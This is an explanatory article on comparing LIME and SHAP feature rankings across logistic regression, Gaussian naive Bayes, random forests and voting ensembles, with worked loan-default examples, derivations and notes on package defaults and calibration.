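# Do LIME and SHAP feature rankings stay the same across classifiers? How to compare them and test them for necessity and sufficiency

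## What is being compared: four classifiers, two explanation methods and their rankings

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each gives every input feature (a column of the data, such as age or income) a number, called its attribution, that shows how much the feature contributed to the prediction and in which direction. Sorting the features by the size of their attributions produces a feature ranking. Many readers look only at the top two or three features, which may depend on the type of classifier and on the choice between LIME and SHAP.

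Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, compared LIME and SHAP feature rankings across four standard classifiers trained on records of drilled oil and gas prospects: logistic regression, Gaussian naive Bayes, a random forest and a voting ensemble of those three. On prospects held back from training, all four were right between 73% and 75% of the time. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one classifier, and little help in interpreting any differences between their rankings.

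### Four ways to reach a probability

A tabular classifier learns from a table in which each row is a past example, with its feature values and a known answer, which Gerbing (2026) calls the target in *Classify*. After training, the classifier predicts a category for a new row that has no answer. Suppose a lender's table lists four features for each past loan (late payments, debt as a share of income, income, and years in the current job) and whether the borrower defaulted. For a new applicant, each of the four classifiers computes a probability of default. A threshold, usually 0.5 as in LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning* slides, then turns the probability into a class, and the lender refuses any applicant whose probability is above the threshold.

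**Logistic regression** multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes the total through an S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The total is in log-odds. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* uses the example of a probability of 0.8, where the odds are 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. One more late payment adds the same amount to every applicant's log-odds.

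**Gaussian naive Bayes** fits two bell curves to each feature, one for loans that defaulted and one for loans that were repaid. For a new applicant, it calculates how typical each value is under each curve, multiplies the results together with the overall share of defaults, and uses Bayes' theorem to get a probability. It is called naive because it assumes that features are independent of one another once the class is known, so if two columns carry nearly the same information, it counts that information twice. *Naive Bayes*, a guide in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, calls the method a decent classifier but a bad estimator of probabilities. This matters here because LIME and SHAP often explain the probability and not just the class.

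**A random forest** is a large set of decision trees that sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "more than two late payments?". Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training rows, and each split uses a feature chosen from a random subset, so the trees make partly different mistakes. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide, the library averages the trees' probabilities, whereas the original method let each tree vote for a class.

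**A voting ensemble** combines trained classifiers. Hard voting picks the class predicted most often, while soft voting takes a weighted average of the classifiers' probabilities. Suppose logistic regression gives our applicant a 0.40 chance of default, naive Bayes 0.90 and the forest 0.45. With equal weights, hard voting predicts no default by two votes to one, so the loan is approved. Soft voting gives a 0.58 chance of default, so the loan is refused.

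Weights can matter much more than this. Chowdhury and colleagues used 1:5:1, with the 5 on naive Bayes, and scikit-learn's example of soft voting gives the same classifier the same weight. Under hard voting, these weights would make the ensemble's predictions identical to those of naive Bayes. In the prospect data the ensemble's training accuracy (78.2%) differs slightly from that of naive Bayes (77.8%), so it must have averaged probabilities. Naive Bayes still has five sevenths of the weight in that average, so agreement between it and the ensemble shouldn't be read as agreement between independent models.

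### What LIME and SHAP do

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain a prediction, LIME creates many artificial variants of the case, collects the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, with variants closer to the case counting more. The linear model's weights are the attributions. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, and Molnar's chapter *LIME* compares the method to probing a black box as often as one likes. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation is a short weighted list in which sneezing and headache count as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue counts as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what doctors know about flu.

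*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known, and divides the full difference between that value and the actual prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time and measures how much each changes the prediction. Because that change can depend on which features have already been added, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

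In the loan case, suppose the lender's random forest predicts a 30% probability of default on average and 53% for our applicant, who has three late payments and a high debt share. Late payments weigh most in this forest when debt is high, so they add 10 percentage points if they enter before the debt share and 26 if they enter after it. The debt share adds 4 points if it enters first and 20 if it enters second. The pair adds 30 points in either order, and averaging over the two orders gives late payments 18 and the debt share 12. Income subtracts 5 points and years in the job subtract 2, whatever the order. Adding all four contributions to the average gives the applicant's probability, 30 + 18 + 12 − 5 − 2 = 53%.

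Feature contributions also depend on order in fitted models. Biecek and Burzykowski's chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a random forest's prediction of whether an eight-year-old boy in first class would survive the Titanic. The contributions of his fare and his class changed sign from one order to another, which is a reason to be cautious about the single averaged figure.

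### From attributions to a ranking

Sorting by size and ignoring the sign puts late payments first for our loan applicant, then the debt share, income and years in the job. Income is third although it counts in the applicant's favour. The top-k features are the first k on this list, so the top two here are late payments and the debt share.

The sorting rule alone can change the ranking. For the boy on the Titanic, the attributions were +0.25 for age, −0.09 for gender (male) and +0.02 for travelling first class. Gender ranks second of seven features by absolute size, but last when the features are sorted from most positive to most negative.

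A ranking also applies to only one prediction. Biecek and Burzykowski explain the same forest's prediction for a 47-year-old man in first class, and for him class ranks first, gender second and age only third. Any comparison of classifiers or methods therefore has to use the same person.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Two rankings for the same applicant can differ because they come from different explanation methods, different models or different runs of the same procedure. The table continues the invented loan case, with attributions in percentage points and ranks in brackets.

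| Feature | Forest, SHAP | Forest, LIME | Forest, LIME run again | Logistic regression, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +18 (1) | +9 (2) | +11 (1) | +8 (3) |
| Debt share | +12 (2) | +11 (1) | +10 (2) | +24 (1) |
| Income | −5 (3) | −6 (3) | −5 (3) | −9 (2) |
| Years in job | −2 (4) | −1 (4) | −2 (4) | −1 (4) |

For the same forest, SHAP ranks late payments first and LIME ranks the debt share first. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute such disagreements to different definitions of importance. Roughly, a LIME weight describes how the predicted probability changes with a feature among cases near this one, while a SHAP attribution is the feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that both methods describe a prediction as a sum of feature effects, and that LIME's usual settings do not recover the SHAP values. The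 classifier is the same in both columns, so the difference in ranking is not evidence about the classifier.

The same explanation method can rank features differently for different classifiers. SHAP ranks late payments first for the forest and third for logistic regression. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four classifiers of comparable accuracy to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from people who had not. In the SHAP ranking for the whole group, body mass index came last of ten features for logistic regression and a decision tree, but third for a boosted-tree model. For one person, LIME showed alcohol consumption pushing the prediction towards a heart attack in two of the models and away from it in the other two.

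Running the same method twice on the same model can produce different rankings. LIME draws its artificial variants at random, so a second draw can reorder features whose attributions are close. Sources disagree about how much this matters. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant variants carry little weight. Molnar reports that repeating the sampling can change the explanation, and he counts instability among LIME's really big problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also finds sources of uncertainty in how LIME explanations are fitted that users should not overlook. SHAP rankings can also vary between runs when the software samples feature orders instead of going through them all. The R package that Biecek and Burzykowski use samples 25 orders by default, although seven features have 5,040 possible orders. Retraining a random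 forest with a new random seed adds further variation because it produces different trees.

The noise floor is how much the rankings differ when only the random seed changes, and the other two comparisons mean little without it. In the table, LIME and SHAP rank different features first for the forest, but LIME's top feature also changes with the seed. A single LIME run could therefore show a difference between the methods that disappears with another seed.

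### Why a changed ranking need not be an error

LIME and SHAP describe a model, so they reflect loans or heart attacks only through what the model has learned about them. In the loan case, both models refuse the applicant, at 53% and 52%, but they calculate those figures differently. The forest gives late payments more weight when debt is high. Logistic regression gives them one fixed weight and can't represent that combination unless someone adds a column for it. The two SHAP rankings can therefore differ and both be correct, since each describes a different model.

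Ribeiro and colleagues gave such differences as a reason to use LIME. They explained the predictions that two classifiers, trained to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, made for one newsgroup message. The more accurate classifier, which scored 94% on held-out texts, relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation method that returned the same ranking for both classifiers would have hidden this flaw.

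Salih and colleagues are warier. They call both methods "model-dependent", warn users about this, and ask which of several rankings to consider when the features are correlated and the models are about equally accurate. The worry is justified for anyone who wants to learn what drives heart attacks or defaults in general. If income and debt share are correlated, one model may rely on income and another on debt share with almost the same accuracy, and neither ranking shows which one drives defaults. The worry matters much less for the refused applicant, who wants to know why this lender's classifier gave this answer, because rankings from models the lender does not use are irrelevant to that question.

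### Necessary and sufficient

Even when rankings agree, the features at the top may not belong there. One way to check is to change a feature's value and see what happens to the prediction, which can test whether the feature is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the difference with everyday examples. Air is necessary for human life, though air alone isn't enough to keep anyone alive. Being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine but not necessary, since fish have spines too.

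A feature's value is necessary for a classifier's prediction to the extent that changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that giving the same value to cases from the other class makes the classifier predict the original class for them. Both are matters of degree, so the formal scores are the shares of cases in which the prediction changes.

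In the lender's forest, the three late payments are necessary for our applicant's refusal but not sufficient for it. Without them, the applicant's 53% would fall by 26 points to 27%, and the lender would grant the loan. For an applicant about whom nothing else is known, the same late payments raise the average of 30% by only 10 points, to 40%, which is still below the threshold. SHAP's attribution of 18 is the midpoint between these two effects. Late payments are at the top of the forest's SHAP ranking, but the ranking alone does not show whether they are necessary or sufficient for the refusal.

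## How the choice of classifier changes the ranking before any explanation method is applied

The forest and the logistic regression in the loan case rank late payments differently because they compute the probability differently. Logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes each compute the log-odds as a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's contribution can be read from the model without running LIME or SHAP. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) took these terms as the true contributions and measured how close LIME and SHAP came to them. A random forest has no such sum, and a voting ensemble combines its members' outputs.

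### Logistic regression: weight times value

For features x₁ to xₙ, logistic regression computes

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is a constant and the w's are the fitted weights. The contribution of a feature is its weight times its value, and no term mixes two features.

The ranking still depends on the baseline used to measure contributions. Suppose income has a weight of −0.04 per thousand dollars and late payments have a weight of 0.5 each. For an applicant with an income of $50,000 and three late payments, income contributes −2.0 and late payments contribute +1.5, so income ranks first. But this compares the applicant with someone who has no income. SHAP instead compares the applicant with the average of the background data (the reference rows that supply values for absent features). *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) derives the resulting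 attribution on the log-odds scale, which is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. If the average applicant earns $48,000 and has one late payment, income gets −0.08 and late payments get +1.0, so late payments rank first. Standardising the columns (subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) removes the discrepancy, because the average is then zero.

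Contributions that add up in log-odds do not add up in probability, because the S-shaped curve between the two scales is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Take three features that contribute +3.0, −2.1 and +2.0 to the log-odds, relative to a single reference applicant at 50%. Together they bring the probability to 95%. The exact SHAP values for the probability are +43, −25 and +27 percentage points, so the last two features swap ranks. The negative feature drops to third because adding it last lowers the probability only from 99% to 95%, whereas adding the +2.0 feature last raises it from 71% to 95%. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows the same effect in a tree model, whose most important features rank differently for log-odds than for probabilities.

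### Gaussian naive Bayes: one likelihood ratio per feature

Naive Bayes multiplies the heights of its bell curves at the applicant's values. Dividing the product for default by the product for repayment and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum:

log-odds = log(prior odds) + Σ log [ N(xⱼ; μ₁ⱼ, σ₁ⱼ) / N(xⱼ; μ₀ⱼ, σ₀ⱼ) ]

The prior odds are the share of defaults in the training data divided by the share of repayments. N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with subscript 1 for loans that defaulted and 0 for loans that were repaid. Each term depends on one feature only, and writing it out gives

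log(σ₀/σ₁) + (x − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (x − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²)

If the two curves are equally wide, the squares of x cancel and the term becomes (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² times the signed distance of x from the midpoint between the two means. This is a straight line, as in logistic regression. If the widths differ, a squared term remains, with the coefficient 1/(2σ₀²) − 1/(2σ₁²).

The difference can be drastic. Suppose the debt share averages 30% for repaid loans and 40% for defaulted ones.

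| Debt share of the applicant | Contribution, both standard deviations 10 points | Contribution, 10 points for repaid and 20 for defaulted loans |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.0 | +0.9 |
| 30% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 50% | +1.5 | +1.2 |

In the last column, a debt share of 5% counts as evidence of default, contrary to what a lender would expect, because such a low value is rare in both groups but less rare under the wider curve. According to scikit-learn's *GaussianNB* reference page, the library stores a separate variance for each feature in each class, so the curved version is the normal case. The squared term grows faster than a straight line, so if an applicant has one extreme value, that feature tends to rank first for them, even if logistic regression gives it little weight.

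SHAP adds little to either formula on the log-odds scale. When a model is a sum of one-feature terms, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so its SHAP value is its term minus that term's average over the background data.

### Random forests: steps and interactions

A decision tree divides the applicants into groups, such as those with more than two late payments and a debt share above 40%, and gives everyone in a group the same probability. A forest averages the probabilities from hundreds of trees, so its output also changes in steps. Raising an applicant's debt share from 31% to 34% changes the probability only if some tree has a threshold between those values.

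The boxes also allow interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the lender's forest, late payments add 16 percentage points more when they enter after the debt share than when they enter before it. Those 16 points come from the two features together, so a term for late payments alone could not capture them, and SHAP gives half to each feature. LIME has more trouble with steps, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that for models built from boxes it produces artefacts that can make its explanations misleading.

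Thackshanaramana argues that interactions between features are enough on their own to make tree and linear models rank features differently. In the paper's example, the outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A tree model can learn this product and concentrates its attributions on those two features, while logistic regression approximates it and spreads its attributions across both features and others that correlate with them. More data doesn't remove the difference, because each model only gets closer to the best fit its own form allows.

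That mechanism is convincing, but the paper goes too far in also claiming the converse, that the gap vanishes when the true relationship has no interactions. For example, a risk that is high for both very short and very long job tenures depends on a single feature, with no interaction. Trees and naive Bayes with unequal variances can fit this pattern, but logistic regression can't unless someone adds a squared column. Rankings can also diverge when every effect is linear.

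### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose the lender's table has columns for annual and monthly income, which are identical after standardisation. Suppose also that with only one of them in the table, low income would contribute 1.0 to our applicant's log-odds, and that years in the job, which is independent of income, contributes 0.8. Assume every term averages zero over the background data, so these contributions are also the SHAP values on the log-odds scale.

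| Feature | One income column, either model | Both columns, ridge logistic regression | Both columns, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 1.0 (1) | about 0.5 (tied 2) | 1.0 (tied 1) |
| Monthly income | not in the table | about 0.5 (tied 2) | 1.0 (tied 1) |
| Years in job | 0.8 (2) | 0.8 (1) | 0.8 (3) |

Ridge-penalised logistic regression looks for weights that fit the data well, but pays an extra cost proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Since the columns are identical, the fit depends only on the sum of their two weights, s. For a given sum,

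w₁² + w₂² = s²/2 + (w₁ − w₂)²/2

and the cost is lowest when the weights are equal. Each copy therefore gets half. The halves add up to slightly more than the single weight did, because splitting a weight in two makes it cheaper, but with a light penalty the difference is small. Without any penalty the split is arbitrary: weights that give contributions of 1.3 and −0.3 would fit the data exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, and the ranking would depend on where the fitting software happened to stop.

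Naive Bayes fits its bell curves to one column at a time, so the second copy doesn't affect the first and each counts in full. scikit-learn's *Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers* describes the same double counting for features that are merely correlated. Double counting also changes the prediction. With a constant of zero, logistic regression gives log-odds of 1.8, a probability of 86%, and naive Bayes gives 2.8, or 94%.

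In a forest, each split considers a random subset of the features. If the subset includes only one copy of income, the split can't use the other, and if it includes both, they tie and the software picks one. Over many trees, the copies tend to share the credit about equally, much as under the ridge penalty, though a small forest can divide it unevenly. Duplicating income may also increase its total influence. If each split considers a single randomly chosen feature, income is available at half of the splits when it has one column and at two thirds when it has two. Years in the job would probably come first in the forest too, but this isn't guaranteed.

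So years in the job ranks first in one model and last in another for the same applicant with the same information, even with no interaction or curve involved. Real tables rarely contain exact copies of a column, but they often contain near-copies, such as several measures of debt. One remedy is to add up the attributions of such columns and rank the group as one feature. Income's total attribution is then about 1.0 under logistic regression and 2.0 under naive Bayes, and it ranks ahead of years in the job in both.

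### Why a voting ensemble's attributions are an average

The probability of a soft-voting ensemble is

p = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃

where the a's are the voting weights divided by their sum. Its SHAP values follow from those of the members in three steps.

1. To find the value of a set of known features, SHAP fixes them at the applicant's values, fills in the rest from the background data and averages the predictions. For the ensemble, this average is the weighted average of the members' averages, provided that all of them use the same background rows.
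2. The effect of adding a feature is the difference between two such values, so it too is the weighted average of the members' effects.
3. The SHAP value averages these effects over all orders, which again preserves the weights.

For every feature, then, the ensemble's SHAP value is the sum of its three members' SHAP values, weighted by a₁, a₂ and a₃. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* derives this from the linearity of Shapley values and applies it to ensembles in general. For example, a random forest's SHAP values are the unweighted average of its trees' SHAP values.

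The result holds only if all the attributions are on the probability scale, because soft voting averages probabilities. In the earlier example, the members' probabilities were 0.40, 0.90 and 0.45, and the ensemble's was 0.58. A model that averaged their log-odds instead would have given 0.63. Log-odds attributions for logistic regression therefore can't be combined with probability attributions for the forest.

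The next table repeats the SHAP values from the loan case for logistic regression and the forest, and adds a column for naive Bayes. In the new column, we assume that the applicant has been in the job for an unusually long time, which naive Bayes treats as evidence of default for the same reason as the 5% debt share.

| Feature | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Forest | Ensemble 1:1:1 | Ensemble 1:5:1 |
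|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +8 (3) | +11 (2) | +18 (1) | +12.3 (2) | +11.6 (2) |
| Debt share | +24 (1) | +6 (3) | +12 (2) | +14.0 (1) | +9.4 (3) |
| Income | −9 (2) | −4 (4) | −5 (3) | −6.0 (4) | −4.9 (4) |
| Years in job | −1 (4) | +25 (1) | −2 (4) | +7.3 (3) | +17.4 (1) |

With the 1:5:1 weights of Chowdhury and colleagues, the ensemble's ranking here is the same as the naive Bayes ranking, although the other two models both put years in the job last. Naive Bayes influences the ensemble more than its weight suggests because it gives more extreme probabilities. A model's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and its average prediction, which is 38 points for naive Bayes and 22 and 23 for the others. Naive Bayes therefore supplies 81% of the ensemble's total with five sevenths (71%) of the weight.

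So someone who has explained the three members learns nothing new by explaining the ensemble, even if the weights are equal. Doing so is still a useful check on the software, because if the ensemble's SHAP values differ from the weighted average of the members' values by more than sampling error, the runs probably used different background data or different scales. A feature that gets +15 from one model and −15 from another with the same weight can rank near the top in both but near the bottom in the ensemble, because the two values cancel out.

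LIME behaves in the same way under somewhat stricter conditions. It fits its linear model by weighted ridge regression, whose solution is

β = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Here Z records which artificial variants share each feature's range of values with the explained case, W holds the weights for closeness, λ is the strength of the penalty, and y is the list of the classifier's predictions for the variants. (The formula penalizes the constant like any other coefficient, but the argument also holds if the constant isn't penalized.) Only y depends on the classifier. If the members and the ensemble share the same variants and weights, the ensemble's y is the weighted average of the members' y's. The formula multiplies each y by the same matrix, so the ensemble's coefficients are exactly the same weighted average of the members' coefficients, even with the penalty.

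If each run draws its own variants, the equality holds only approximately. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with many variants and no penalty, LIME's coefficients for a sum of two functions approach the sum of the separate coefficients. When they checked this on a pair of kernel functions, the explanations added up apart from sampling noise. Feature selection can break the equality altogether. LIME can be set to keep only a few features before its final fit, and if it chooses them separately for each model, Z is no longer the same. Testing the ensemble against its members therefore requires turning selection off or using the same features for every model.

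None of this works for hard voting, the default in scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier*. A hard-voting ensemble outputs class labels, not probabilities. SHAP can explain the label, coded as 0 or 1, but the ensemble's attributions can't be derived from those of its members, because a majority vote applies a threshold rather than taking an average.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the applicants to whom it gives a 0.8 chance of default do default. The scikit-learn comparison trained classifiers on 100 artificial rows with 20 features, two of which were random combinations of two others, and tested them on the remaining 99,900 rows. Logistic regression was the best calibrated, though slightly underconfident, meaning its probabilities were a little too close to 0.5. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards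 0 and 1, mainly because it counted the redundant features twice. The forest rarely gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The scikit-learn guide *Probability calibration* explains that a forest can only predict 0 if every tree does, and the trees vary so much that some usually don't. These results are only tendencies. The comparison page warns that another random seed can give widely different results for naive Bayes, and that in its own example the forest was not much more underconfident than logistic regression.

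Poor calibration matters for soft voting because the overconfident member dominates the average, which is why the library recommends soft voting for well-calibrated classifiers. It matters less for the ranking within a single model. Sigmoid calibration passes the classifier's output through a fitted S-shaped curve. If that output is the log-odds, this multiplies all the contributions by one factor and shifts the constant. In the example with two income columns, a factor of 0.64 would bring naive Bayes from 2.8 down to the 1.8 of logistic regression. Each copy of income would then count 0.64 and years in the job 0.51. This corrects the probability without changing the ranking of the log-odds contributions. On the probability scale, the order can change because the curve now bends in a different place.

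The calibration software may also change the model that LIME and SHAP are meant to explain. By default, scikit-learn's tool trains several copies of the classifier, each on a different subset of the data, then calibrates each copy and averages their probabilities. The SHAP values of this ensemble are averages over the calibrated copies. To explain the original classifier, one can freeze it and fit the calibration curve on rows not used to train it. With fewer than about 1,000 such rows, sigmoid calibration is safer than isotonic calibration, which fits a step function and easily overfits small samples.

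### Choices to make before comparing rankings

The classifiers being compared should have similar accuracy on held-out data. If one is much worse than another, a different ranking may only mean that it has learned the data badly. Training accuracy is not a guide to how well a classifier has learned. In the study by Chowdhury and colleagues, the forest classified every training row correctly but only 75% of the held-out rows. The rows to explain should therefore also be held out.

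Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still make different predictions. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the distance between two models' lists of LIME coefficients is at most some factor times the largest difference between their predictions anywhere in the region that LIME samples. For four features and LIME's usual settings, the factor is about 8, so if the models' probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point, the distance is at most about 8 points. But two classifiers that are both right 75% of the time can differ by 50 points on some inputs, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

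**The same preprocessing.** Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the features of 20 datasets in three ways, which barely affected the classifiers' accuracy. For logistic regression, the rank correlation between LIME's attributions and the true contributions (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.50 after standardisation and 0.15 after rescaling every column to run between fixed limits. For naive Bayes, the averages were 0.55 and 0.64. The researchers did not explain why only logistic regression was so sensitive. One possible reason is that its contributions are weight times value, which depends on where zero lies, and its ridge penalty depends on the units. Naive Bayes uses likelihood ratios, which depend on neither because both bell curves shift and stretch with the data. If so, part of the difference they measured came from a change in the "true" contributions, not from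 a failure of LIME.

In scikit-learn's naive Bayes, a feature with a very large variance can shrink the contributions of other features, because the software adds a billionth of the largest variance to every variance to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. For example, if incomes in dollars have a standard deviation of 30,000, their variance is 900 million, so every variance grows by 0.9. This nearly halves the contribution of late payments if their variance is 1. Standardising the columns prevents this.

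All classifiers should learn from the same training rows. Otherwise, a change in the ranking could come from the rows instead of the model. Repeating the comparison with several splits of the data shows how much the choice of rows affects the ranking, and Thackshanaramana used three splits.

If one model refuses an applicant and another approves, the two rankings explain different decisions, so it is unsurprising when they differ. Thackshanaramana therefore compared attributions only for test cases on which all five of the study's models agreed, on average 68.3% of them. A soft-voting ensemble never reduces this share in a two-class problem with a threshold of 0.5, because if its members' predicted probabilities are all on the same side of 0.5, so is their average.

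The filter removes the cases on which the models disagree, including many near the threshold, where an applicant has the most reason to ask for an explanation. It also counts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as agreement. Anyone who uses it should report what share of the cases remains and how far apart the models' probabilities are on them.

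## How to produce LIME and SHAP rankings that can be compared

"Default settings" does not fully describe a LIME or SHAP run, because the defaults differ between packages, between versions of the same package and, for SHAP, between types of classifier. More sampling removes some of the resulting differences. Other differences come from settings that change what the attributions measure, so two rankings for the same applicant can disagree even when neither contains an error.

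### How LIME explains one prediction

The LIME documentation for the Python package gives the defaults for tabular data. An explanation takes five steps.

1. **Sampling.** LIME creates 5,000 artificial applicants from summary statistics of the training data. It draws each column separately, so any correlation between columns disappears.
2. **Binning.** LIME cuts every continuous column into quartiles, ranges that each hold a quarter of the training rows. For each artificial applicant, it picks a quartile at random and then a value within it. The classifier receives the value. The linear model receives only a 1 if the value is in the same quartile as the real applicant's, and a 0 otherwise.
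3. **Distance weights.** An artificial applicant at distance D from the real one gets the weight exp(−D²/2σ²). The kernel width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With binning, D² is simply the number of columns that received a 0.
4. **Feature selection.** LIME keeps at most ten features.
5. **Ridge fit.** A weighted ridge regression predicts the classifier's output from the remaining columns, and LIME returns its coefficients in order of absolute size.

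The weights decrease slowly with distance. With the lender's four columns, σ is 1.5, so an artificial applicant who differs in one column has a weight of 0.80, and one who differs in all four has a weight of 0.41. The weight for differing in every column is 0.41 for any number of columns, because D² and σ² are then both proportional to that number. Ribeiro and colleagues' argument that distant variants carry little weight therefore doesn't fit these defaults well.

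Turning off the binning doesn't make the explanation local either, because LIME then draws values from a normal distribution centred on the column's average. Setting `sample_around_instance` centres it on the applicant instead. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* discusses merging the sampling and weighting steps by drawing more variants near the case being explained, which Laugel and colleagues recommended in 2018.

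LIME's method for selecting features depends on how many the user requests. For six or fewer, it adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits a model to all the features once and keeps those with the highest weights. Requesting three features can therefore give a different top three from requesting ten and reading the first three.

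The other problem arises only without binning. The "highest weights" method then selects features by weight multiplied by the applicant's standardised value, but LIME ranks the selected features by weight alone. If the applicant's value for a feature is nearly average, LIME can drop that feature even when it would have ranked first. Setting the selection method to `none` avoids both problems.

The ridge penalty matters much less. With four binned columns, 5,000 variants and the package's penalty of 1, it shrinks the coefficients by about 0.2%.

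Other software changes these defaults. KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer*, a wrapper around the Python package, turns binning off by default. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, another wrapper, sets the kernel width to 25. With four columns, an artificial applicant who differs in all of them still gets a weight of 99.7%, so the weighting has almost no effect. The R package lime measures closeness by Gower distance, which scales the difference in each column to that column's range and then averages them, whereas the Python package uses Euclidean distance.

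### How SHAP values are computed

SHAP averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula in terms of sets of features instead of orders:

φⱼ = Σ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! × [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)]

The sum runs over every set J of features that doesn't contain feature j, and d is the number of features. The value v(J) is the average prediction when only the features in J are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in J come before j.

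With four features, the fraction is 1/4 when J is empty or contains all three other features, and 1/12 for each of the six sets in between. In the lender's forest, late payments add 10 points when J excludes the debt share and 26 points when J includes it. Four sets fall in each group, and each group has a total weight of 1/2, so the SHAP value for late payments is the average of 10 and 26, which is 18.

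There are 2^d possible sets, so the software must either take a shortcut or sample them. The Python package has separate explainers for different kinds of model.

**KernelSHAP** works for any classifier. It switches features on (the applicant's value) and off in many patterns, and fits a linear model to the resulting average predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that this regression returns the SHAP values if a pattern with s features switched on has the weight

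(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of patterns with s features on. For four features, the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 for one, two and three features on. LIME also fits a weighted linear model to ones and zeros, but its weights only decrease with distance from the applicant, and its zeros stand for "a different quartile" and not for "unknown".

According to the SHAP documentation for KernelExplainer, the default number of patterns is 2,048 plus two per feature. This covers every pattern for up to 11 features, so the result is exact for the given background data if feature selection is off. With 12 or more features, KernelSHAP samples patterns, and its results vary between runs.

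Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP also keeps only ten features by default and gives the rest an attribution of zero. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion (AIC) to choose features when they had evaluated less than 20% of the patterns. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on census records with 12 features and turned this selection off, because several features with attributions of exactly zero would have tied in the rankings.

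**TreeSHAP** computes exact SHAP values quickly by using the structure of the trees. According to the SHAP page on TreeExplainer, if the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP replaces absent features with values from those rows. Otherwise, it follows the trees and uses the number of training rows that reached each leaf. The first method ignores correlations between features, while the second lets correlations in the training data affect the averages.

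**LinearSHAP** needs no sampling. If it treats features as independent, it uses the closed form given earlier for logistic regression, weight × (value − background mean).

The SHAP page on LinearExplainer also describes an alternative that takes correlations into account. Suppose a linear model uses income with a weight of 1 and ignores savings, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Both columns are standardised and normally distributed, and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on both. The method that assumes independent features gives income a SHAP value of 1 and savings a value of 0. The correlation-aware method gives them 0.6 and 0.4, because savings help predict income, which determines the model's prediction.

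The documentation calls the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". A comparison of classifiers should normally use the first, because the aim is to find which features each model relies on. It should also use the same approach for every classifier. Running TreeSHAP without background data on the forest and KernelSHAP on the other classifiers would mix the two approaches and could produce differences unrelated to the classifiers.

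The choice of background rows also matters. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows for TreeSHAP. For KernelSHAP, Patel used 40 real rows instead of the cluster averages that the documentation suggests for larger problems. Averaging the numeric codes for two occupations can produce a code that belongs to no occupation.

### Disagreement on a purely linear model

LIME and SHAP can rank a linear model's features differently even when neither explanation has any sampling error. For example, a model might score applicants as 2x₁ + x₂, where both features are standardised, and an applicant might be 0.2 standard deviations above average on x₁ and 1.5 above average on x₂.

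| | First feature | Second feature | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 2 | 1 | |
| Distance from the mean | 0.2 | 1.5 | |
| LIME without binning | 2 | 1 | First feature |
| SHAP | 0.4 | 1.5 | Second feature |
| LIME with quartile bins | about 0.87 | about 1.69 | Second feature |

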